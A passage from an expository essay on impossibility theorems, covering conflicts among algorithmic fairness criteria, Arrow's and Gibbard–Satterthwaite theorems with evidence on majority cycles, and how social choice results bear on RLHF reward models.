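Bell and colleagues tested the idea on five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese credit records, Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaires and New York census records. These supplied 16 prediction tasks, and 32 pairings of a task with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimisation program searched for a way to select a fixed number of people so that each group's two error rates and predictive value were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. About 30 per cent of the selections had to be mistakes, to imitate an imperfect tool.

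The program succeeded for 29 of the 32 pairings with at least some list sizes, and for 15 of them with every size. One of the three failures was the German exam, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural candidates and 9 per cent for urban ones. In the diabetes data the base rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, and the program succeeded only when it selected between 5 and 10 per cent of people. As in the last row of the table above, it is easier to meet all the criteria when a tool selects very few people. That may be acceptable for a tutoring scheme with few places, but it is harder to accept in a test for diabetes.

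A more serious limitation is that the program was given everyone's true outcome, so it could choose exactly which mistakes to make, and for whom. A real tool has only recorded features, and it makes mistakes wherever those features are misleading. The experiment therefore shows that fair selections exist, but not that a model can learn to make them. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, a model that selects them also exists, since a function could store the right answer for each person. They leave open how to find a model that works on new people, for whom the stored answers are useless.

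*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) provides some evidence about trained models, though it tests only one fairness constraint at a time. Narla took models from eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, farm lending and healthcare, and applied a common correction that gives each group its own cutoffs. The correction narrowed the gap between groups' selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points.

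Most of the failures among the large gaps came from small samples. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compares the most and least favoured groups however small they are. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs using data the model had not been trained on. No impossibility theorem covers these obstacles, which can determine whether a real tool meets even one criterion.

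Narla's lending data also show the danger of auditing a single measure. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The correction made the rates nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.97, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every quarter, twice the true rate. Some of the increase in predicted defaults may come from the correction's different way of scoring accuracy, because Narla did not separate its effect from that of the fairness constraint.

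### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The proofs concern only conflicts among fairness criteria, but people often confuse these with a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Even the abstract of Bell and colleagues' paper describes the theorem as requiring trade-offs between fairness and performance.

Whether enforcing a single fairness criterion reduces accuracy is an empirical question. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied problems in which an agency has limited resources to allocate. They found negligible trade-offs whatever the policy area, the scale of resources or the relative size of the protected groups. According to Bell and colleagues, the study covered four policy problems, and its method made false negative rates similar across groups without reducing predictive value.

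They suspected that limited resources were the reason, which is plausible. When a programme has a fixed number of places, a small correction replaces people just above the cutoff in one group with people just below it in another. These people have similar estimated risks, so each swap reduces accuracy only slightly.

But the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns one fairness criterion at a time, so it does not show that conflicting criteria can be satisfied together. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7 per cent. The two studies differ in the error rate they equalised, the share of people selected and the kind of decision, and any of these could explain the different results.

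Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, add that the loss of accuracy depends on the fairness criterion. Equalising error rates often reduces accuracy only slightly, they argue, whereas demographic parity (equal selection rates) has a proven minimum level of error. The shares of people whom a tool misclassifies in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 12 percentage points in Broward County. COMPAS misclassified roughly 36 per cent of black defendants and 33 per cent of white ones, a total of 69 points, so the minimum would constrain only a much more accurate tool.

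Dai and Xiao argue that researchers should keep conflicting measures, rather than drop all but one, and work out how much inconsistency is acceptable. They give three reasons. Each measure expresses somebody's idea of fairness, several measures capture more of a vague concept than one does, and training a model on conflicting goals may stop it from exploiting quirks of any single goal. The COMPAS dispute supports the first reason, since an audit that left out false positive rates would have missed the defendants' main complaint. The evidence for the third is less directly related to fairness, and includes a gain of 2.3 points on a test of labelling objects in indoor scenes. Reporting several measures is easier than satisfying them. When base rates are far apart, there may be no useful tool that meets all the chosen tolerances, and somebody must then decide which one to widen.

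### Were the conflicting criteria worth pursuing?

A proof that the criteria conflict matters much less if some of them are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction.

Hedden's argument rests on an example with coins. Everyone in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 50 per cent. The algorithm ignores which room people are in, and no other method could predict better, so it is hard to see how it could treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Suppose that in room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, 10 people have 60 per cent coins and 10 have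 40 per cent coins. The expected number of heads is 10 in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the expected false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the positive predictive values are 75 and 60 per cent. Hedden accepts that such gaps can be evidence of unfairness, but denies that they are unfair in themselves.

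An obvious reply is that risk tools have much less information about people than the algorithm has about coins. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, but a defendant's score is based on the records of other people who shared some of the features a designer chose to record. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's conclusion does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the criteria might still be necessary for them.

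Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of how a designer's choice of information can matter. Suppose that 20 per cent of both black and white defendants reoffend, and that a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent. A malicious designer uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores such information for white defendants and scores them all at 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains only black defendants. An auditor who checked error rates would see the problem at once, because the false positive rate for white defendants would be zero. Hedden can reply that calibration was only a candidate for a necessary condition of fairness, and that the error rates here are just evidence of unfairness. That is a good reply, but auditors still have a reason to check error rates if they are evidence.

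Hedden's argument is also about predictions, whereas most complaints are about decisions. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle for decisions: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of morally arbitrary social traits. If whether someone would reoffend is the feature that justifies detention, then black and white defendants who would not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, which means equal false positive rates. Someone who thinks a court may act only on the risk it can estimate will reject that choice of feature. The theorems made this disagreement hard to avoid, though they cannot settle it.

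Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, worry that the phrase "impossibility of fairness" encourages people to avoid fairness. Three particular statistics cannot all be perfectly balanced, but calling that balance fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The phrase can also lead to resignation, since every answer may seem equally good if none is right. There is evidence of such overreading in two conclusions Hedden quotes, one scholar's that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program" and Mayson's that "Race neutrality is not attainable". Green and Hu add that attention to gaps between groups distracted researchers from COMPAS's high error rates for everyone.

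The theorems have also influenced arguments in court. Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that opposed risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, partly because fairness measures conflict. This is a weak argument for returning to judges' own predictions, because the theorems apply to those too. It is a stronger argument for basing fewer decisions on predictions of any kind.

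In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) criticises the usual choice between picking one criterion and balancing several, because both options address only the moment of decision. Green recommends reducing both the social inequalities that produce different base rates and the harm caused by unfavourable decisions. The first reform would bring base rates closer to equality, where the theorems make an exception. The second leaves the statistical conflict in place but makes it less harmful. In the earlier sentencing example, if a high-risk rating added one month instead of twelve, the average difference between the groups would fall from about two months to about five days. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who otherwise defend a single cutoff, similarly suggest that courts could require supervision in the community instead of jail.

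The main difficulty is getting such reforms adopted. A county that buys a risk tool cannot equalise schooling, housing and policing before the next bail hearing. Raghavan notes that private companies may lack the expertise and the incentive to analyse social inequality. Using predictions to offer help instead of punishment does not remove the conflict, although Raghavan thinks people may object less to the remaining disparities.

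## What does Arrow's theorem rule out, and how did voting research respond?

Researchers have had since 1951 to respond to Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, compared with about ten years for the fairness theorems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved it as a graduate student, and it founded modern *social choice theory*, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. People now also cite the theorem when discussing AI systems trained on human preferences.

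The theorem generalises a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. The group therefore has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option head to head.

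Arrow listed conditions that any voting method ought to meet and asked which methods meet them, whereas earlier writers had studied particular methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form.

- *Any preferences allowed*: the rule produces a result whatever rankings people submit.
- *A consistent ranking*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
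- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

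In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a voter who can move some option from the bottom of the group ranking to the top by changing only their own ballot, and that this voter is a dictator.

1. Suppose every voter ranks B either first or last. Then the group must also rank B first or last. Otherwise some option A would be at least as high as B, and some option C at least as low. Let every voter now move C above A. Because B sits at one end of each ballot, they can do this without changing any comparison with B. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so A is at least as high as C. But unanimity requires C to be above A.
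2. Start with B last on every ballot, and therefore last for the group. Move B to the top of one ballot after another until it is first on all of them, and therefore first for the group. By step 1, B never stops in between, so one voter's change takes it from last to first. Call this voter the pivot.
3. Let the pivot rank A above B and B above C. Voters before the pivot rank B first, voters after the pivot rank it last, and all of them order A and C as they like. On A against B, the ballots match those just before the pivot's change, when the group had B last, so A is above B. On B against C, they match those just after it, when the group had B first, so B is above C. The group therefore ranks A above C, even if everyone but the pivot disagrees. By independence, this holds wherever B stands on the ballots.
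4. Running the argument with C in B's place gives a voter who decides A against B. That voter must be the same pivot, whose change in step 2 altered the group's ranking of A and B. The same reasoning covers every other pair, so the pivot is a dictator.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a related theorem about voting rules that choose a single winner from three or more candidates. If such a rule lets any candidate win and has no dictator, some voter will sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

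Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give an example that uses the *Borda count*. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose 104 voters rank L first, B second and U third, 98 rank them B, L, U, and 7 rank them U, B, L. B wins with 307 points to L's 306. If two of L's supporters falsely rank B last, L wins. But if all of L's supporters rank B last and all of B's supporters rank L last, U wins with 216 points, although all but seven voters like it least.

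### Ways out, and what each costs

One escape is to stop requiring the rule to handle every possible set of preferences. In 1948 Duncan Black studied options that lie along a line, such as tax rates. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite then defeats every rival. If it is 30 per cent, the median voter and everyone who wants a lower rate form a majority against 35 per cent. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three voters do not fit this pattern. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but each of A, B and C is ranked last by one of Condorcet's voters.

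However, the rule works only if voters have suitable preferences, and they will not when they are deciding how to divide something among themselves. If three people divide a cake by majority vote, two of them can always outvote the third and take some of the third's share, so every division loses to another.

Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking helps only partly. Suppose only the group's strict preferences must be consistent, so x can tie with y and y with z even though x ranks above z. Gibbard showed that every rule meeting Arrow's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree. Each member can also veto any preference of the group. If the oligarchy includes everyone, any outright disagreement produces a tie.

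The Borda count violates independence. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) describes 100 voters: 51 rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 14 rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, but B wins the Borda count by 114 points to A's 102, because 49 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a slim majority should count against broad acceptability. A more serious problem is that if 13 of A's supporters move C above B, B's score drops to 101 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. A's supporters could do this on purpose, and someone who controls nominations could get a similar effect by adding a candidate.

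Another response is to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, and each candidate's chance of winning equals their share of first choices. The drawbacks are that a candidate with 1 per cent support sometimes wins and that a compromise candidate whom everyone ranks second never does. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, any rule that uses chance, never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other must amount to drawing a ballot, though some ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others.

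The economist Amartya Sen questioned the information that Arrow's rules receive. A ranking does not show whether a voter mildly prefers A to B or desperately needs A. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Sen explains that measuring the strength of preferences is not enough to escape the theorem. If Ann and Ben rate a road at +10 and −8 on their own scales, the numbers cannot be meaningfully added unless a point means the same on both scales.

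Comparing how well off different people are does avoid the impossibility, and rough comparisons are enough. If we can judge who is worse off, we can rank policies by how the worst-off person fares, which meets all of Arrow's conditions. Sen's example of a rough comparison is that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

Anyone who takes this approach has to defend comparing one person's welfare with another's. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins had persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis, and Arrow followed that consensus. Sen suggests comparing incomes, or what people are able to do and be, partly because people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to be content with little. Choosing what to compare is then a moral judgement. If voters supply the information, they have a reason to exaggerate.

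In the mid-1960s the economist William Baumol wrote that statements about welfare economics, the study of which policies make a society better off, bore "an ill-concealed resemblance to obituary notices". Sen thinks the gloom was a mistake, because being close to an impossibility doesn't make a theory weak. A theorist who wants to single out one rule by its properties adds requirements until only one rule meets them all, and one more requirement would leave none. Successful theories of this kind are therefore always close to an impossibility.

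The theorem also helped show what information was missing. Once Sen and others allowed comparisons of welfare between people, they could build measures of poverty, inequality and national income that took account of distribution. This account comes from Sen, who largely built the programme himself, but the technical claim is sound. Arrow's theorem steered this research well, though slowly, since Sen's main results date from 1970. Economists had given up comparing people's welfare before Arrow began, so his theorem was not the reason they stopped.

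### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

In political science, William Riker's *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) drew a darker conclusion, rejecting any theory of democracy in which policy is supposed to follow the will of the people. As Mackie reports the argument, elections can at best remove officials from time to time. One ground is that majorities may cycle, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda. In Condorcet's example, if the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then votes on the winner against A, A wins. Another ground is that reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as in the example with 100 voters. An outcome might then reflect the procedure more than anyone's preferences.

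According to Ingham (2013), the usual reply is to challenge Riker's factual premise, and Mackie does this in the most detail. Mackie argues that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter, and re-examines every serious published example. These include Riker's accounts of Lincoln's election and of votes in Congress on the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico. A roll call records a choice between two options, so anyone who claims to have found a cycle must infer the rest of each member's ranking. Mackie contends that Riker inferred wrongly. The review *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds this a powerful indictment of poorly supported claims that people repeated because they suited prevailing opinion, but a less convincing account of where Riker's theory goes wrong.

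Arrow's theorem alone is not enough to support Riker's theory. The theorem is a worst-case result, whereas Riker's conclusion requires troublesome sets of preferences to be common enough to cast doubt on ordinary elections. Some readers went much further than Riker. Mackie recalls an acquaintance who knew China well saying that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China therefore needed a paternalistic dictatorship. That does not follow, since dictatorship also violates one of Arrow's conditions.

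### How often do majorities cycle?

The answer was still unsettled when Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*. Most elections record only voters' first choices, which are not enough to detect a cycle. Better data have since become available.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys that asked people to rate parties or candidates on an 11-point scale after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They found no cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. The ratings are stated feelings rather than votes, and the sample omits some American presidential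 elections because the survey asked about only two candidates.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analysed actual ranked ballots.

| Source of ballots | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The rate is below 1 per cent in the public elections but 26 per cent in the online polls, probably because the polls tend to have many options and few voters, which makes both ties and cycles more likely. Both American cases were close. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021 with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, there would have been no cycle.

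These figures undermine the claim that cycles make elections meaningless. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where members bargain over money and several issues at once, and where Riker found many of his examples. They also don't refute his point that different voting rules can pick different winners. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices. Bob Kiss won under the city's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes in each round and transfers those votes. Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Such cases are also rare. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that this method almost always elects the Condorcet winner.

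### Computational hardness as a shield

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter would sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, but not that the voter can work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed protecting elections by making that too hard to compute.

For many common rules, including the Borda count, the search was easy even for a computer of the time. The manipulator puts the favoured candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ballot will make the favourite win.

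That method fails for a rule adapted from chess tournaments. A candidate's score is the number of rivals they beat head to head, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up a ballot can therefore help another indirectly. Votes are still easy to count under this rule, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a practical time, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

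As with most hardness results, the protection is conditional. It is also a worst-case result, as Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged. Typical elections might still be easy to manipulate, and those with few candidates certainly are. With five candidates, for example, a computer can try all 120 possible ballots. The same worst-case limitation affects attempts to use hardness results to argue against verifying AI systems.

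Later researchers asked whether any reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that unless a rule is close to a dictatorship or to ignoring one of the three candidates, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability that is not negligible. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the approach to four or more candidates. For a rule that treats candidates alike, they proved that the share of possible elections in which someone can gain by lying is at least

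10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰

where n is the number of voters, q the number of candidates, and ε the rule's distance from a dictatorship. They conclude that hardness cannot hide manipulation completely.

"Not negligible" is a technical term here, meaning that the bound shrinks fairly slowly as elections grow, but the bound itself is tiny. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, the guaranteed minimum share of manipulable elections is less than one in 10³¹, whatever the value of ε. The true share may be far higher, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), which extends the approach to rules that favour some candidates, says that its own bounds are not tight. But the bound alone does not show that ordinary elections are easy to manipulate.

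Results about groups of voters are more informative. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a simple procedure for finding manipulations of the Borda count. It can miss a manipulation that would work for a given group, but it would always find one if the group had one more member. They also report that, under many rules, a group much larger than the square root of the number of voters can almost always change the result, while a much smaller group almost never can. In an election with 10,000 voters, the threshold is around 100 people. These results suggest that the difficulty of computing a manipulation offers little protection against a large, organised group, and that a lone voter can rarely manipulate the result at all.

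Most of this work assumes that votes are random or nearly so, which real votes are not. Faliszewski and Procaccia therefore regarded the question as open in 2010. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States* reports that American ranked-choice elections resist strategic voting in practice. One explanation is that few groups are both large enough to change the result and well enough informed about everyone else's ballots. This is likelier than computational hardness, since these elections average about five candidates.

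## Does Arrow's theorem limit AI systems trained on human preferences?

Companies that build chatbots train one model on the judgements of many people who disagree. Their standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model to score well on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of outputs. Fitting the reward combines those comparisons into one ranking, much as an election combines votes. In the simplest setting, Arrow's theorem applies to this process, and the condition that fails is independence of irrelevant alternatives. That failure is a real drawback, but it is far from proof that nobody can align a chatbot with a diverse public.

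### How a reward model counts votes

In RLHF, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and people called labellers say which of two they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each response x a number r(x). Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that someone prefers x to y at

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

If two responses have equal rewards, people are expected to choose each one half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, they are expected to choose it 73 per cent of the time. The developers fit the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded choices most likely. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-reward responses while keeping it close to the original model.

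The formula describes a single person with slightly erratic tastes, but the choices come from many people, and the reward model has no record of who made which one. Fitting the model therefore combines conflicting preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranking matches the Borda count, provided that developers compare all pairs equally often and the rewards can take any values. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates, and that total is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted total, so the rewards rank responses by Borda score.

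Suppose 51 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49. But the best-fitting rewards are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every pair wrong but reproduces the totals exactly, with 149 points for B, 102 for A and 49 for C. A chatbot trained on these rewards would favour B.

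As in the earlier election with 100 voters, B may well be the better choice, because it is more broadly acceptable. In other cases the Borda count serves people badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though the students who need the information benefit far more from seeing it than the others do from not seeing it.

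No analysis of the comparisons can always correct this. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second is better on average. If those values were 1 and −3, it would be worse on average. The vote splits evenly in both cases, so the data look the same.

### What Arrow's and Sen's theorems imply for RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a second impossibility theorem to RLHF, and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

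When rewards can take any values and developers compare all pairs equally often, the fit meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence, just as the Borda count does. In the example, independence fails because adding C puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If developers had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward.

The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developers happened to sample. Labellers also have the same reason to lie about their preferences as voters under the Borda count.

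These are defects, but they don't support Mishra's broader conclusion that no voting rule can train AI through RLHF while "treating each reinforcer equally" (reinforcers are labellers). The Borda count treats all labellers equally. Arrow's theorem rules out equal treatment only if the rule must also satisfy independence and the other conditions.

Mishra's claim about universal alignment rests on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own.

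Mishra illustrates the theorem with three statements a chatbot might make about a political party, namely that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One labeller ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the right to decide between 1 and 3. Another ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the right to decide between 2 and 3. These rankings don't produce the contradiction Mishra claims, because statement 2 respects both rights and no other statement is unanimously preferred to it. There would be a contradiction if the second labeller ranked them 1, 2, 3. The first labeller's right would then put 3 above 1, the second's would put 2 above 3, and both labellers would prefer 1 to 2.

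The theorem holds despite the faulty example, but it is a worst-case result about a single choice that covers everyone. A chatbot can give different users different answers. If users care only about their own conversations, giving each user what they want violates no right and no unanimous preference. The conflict arises only if some people also care what the chatbot tells others. Some do, but Mishra's statement that any agent built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension" does not follow. Mishra's practical advice, that developers should disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups, makes sense without either theorem.

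Reward models also differ from elections in ways that Arrow did not consider, and Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that these differences prevent well-known results from applying immediately. Voters rank every candidate, whereas labellers judge a few pairs and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has judged. Labellers' choices are also noisy. People choose more consistently when they care more, so how often they choose a response partly indicates how strongly they prefer it, which Arrow's ballots leave out.

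### Rewards built from shared features

A reward model scores new responses using features they share with old ones. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and they assume that each labeller's ranking also comes from some set of weights. This assumption makes many rankings impossible, so Arrow's condition that voters may submit any ranking fails and his theorem does not apply directly.

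The standard method nevertheless does worse here than in Arrow's setting, because it can violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove this for Bradley–Terry fitting and for a broad class of similar methods, even when every labeller supplies a complete ranking. Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough to show the problem. In the table, 60 per cent of labellers give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40 per cent give them −1 and 0.

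| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.495 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.326 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but S gets the lower reward. The best-fitting weights are about 0.17 and 0.16. Because they are nearly equal, S loses more reward on the first feature than it gains on the second. The fit depends mainly on comparisons between responses with very different features, and R and S are so alike that their comparison hardly affects it.

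One possible fix is to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This recovers the majority's ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. But Ge and colleagues prove that, with rewards of this kind, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes violate unanimity.

They therefore propose a rule that scores each response by how many rivals it beats by majority vote, known as its Copeland score. To satisfy unanimity, the rule considers only rankings that respect every preference all labellers share. It gives first place to the highest-scoring response that some set of weights can put first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this fairly quickly. The rule also always ranks first any response that more than half of labellers put first.

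It is unclear how much this matters for real chatbots. The unfair gap in the table is tiny, and S and R are almost the same response. With enough features, any set of rewards is possible, and the fit matches the Borda count again, which respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to provide a way of comparing methods, not to outperform existing ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) follows up with a practical algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than standard fitting on both synthetic and real data.

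### Do majorities cycle over chatbot responses?

No reward can represent a majority cycle, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward agrees with the majority on every pair. They then ask how common cycles are.

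In their main model, each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If at least three labellers each rank all n responses, and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. For three responses, a simulation found cycles in about 6 per cent of the possible divisions of opinion. Every cycle contains a cycle of three, and nine responses contain 84 groups of three, so there are many more chances for one to occur.

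Liu and colleagues present this as the impossibility of fully aligning models with human preferences through rewards. Their model supports a weaker conclusion, because its cycles come from asking so few people. In the population as a whole, a person prefers x to y with probability

λ(x) / (λ(x) + λ(y))

where λ is the response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights, so a reward model can represent the population perfectly. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, cycles disappear as developers ask more people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reverses this when it cites the theorem, stating that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

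Real disagreement may contain cycles that persist no matter how many people take part, because people differ in their values and not only by chance. The model gives no estimate of how often that happens.

The same five researchers reach a more favourable conclusion in a second paper, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They prove that standard fitting ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and reproduces the full majority ranking whenever there is one. Here they assume that exactly one person judges each pair, whereas Liu and colleagues assume at least three.

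With one judge per pair, every win rate is 0 or 100 per cent. A response's Borda score is then the number of rivals it beats, so a response that beats them all must come first. Cycles can still occur, but then there is no majority ranking for the fitted ranking to contradict. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

Neither paper measures how many people judge each pair in the data used to train commercial chatbots. Xiao and colleagues argue that a second labeller would double the cost, but they also mention studies that assume developers combine several labels by majority vote.

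Even if their assumption is right, the result offers limited reassurance, because each "majority" is a single person. In the earlier example, where 51 per cent rank A first, suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. The fitted reward then puts A first only 26 per cent of the time and B first 49 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which probably moves it back towards average win rates and the Borda count.

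Xiao and colleagues think standard RLHF succeeds on these criteria largely by accident, because budgets are tight. They recommend that developers who do collect several labels per pair first take a majority vote on each pair. This would put A first in the example, but it would require many more labels.

### How much welfare is lost

A majority vote does not show how much people gain or lose, so a rule can meet every majority criterion and still leave people badly off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They suppose each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's *distortion* is the highest average value any chatbot could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means people can end up with half the average value that was possible.

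Each person in the model chooses x over y with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that person's own values multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

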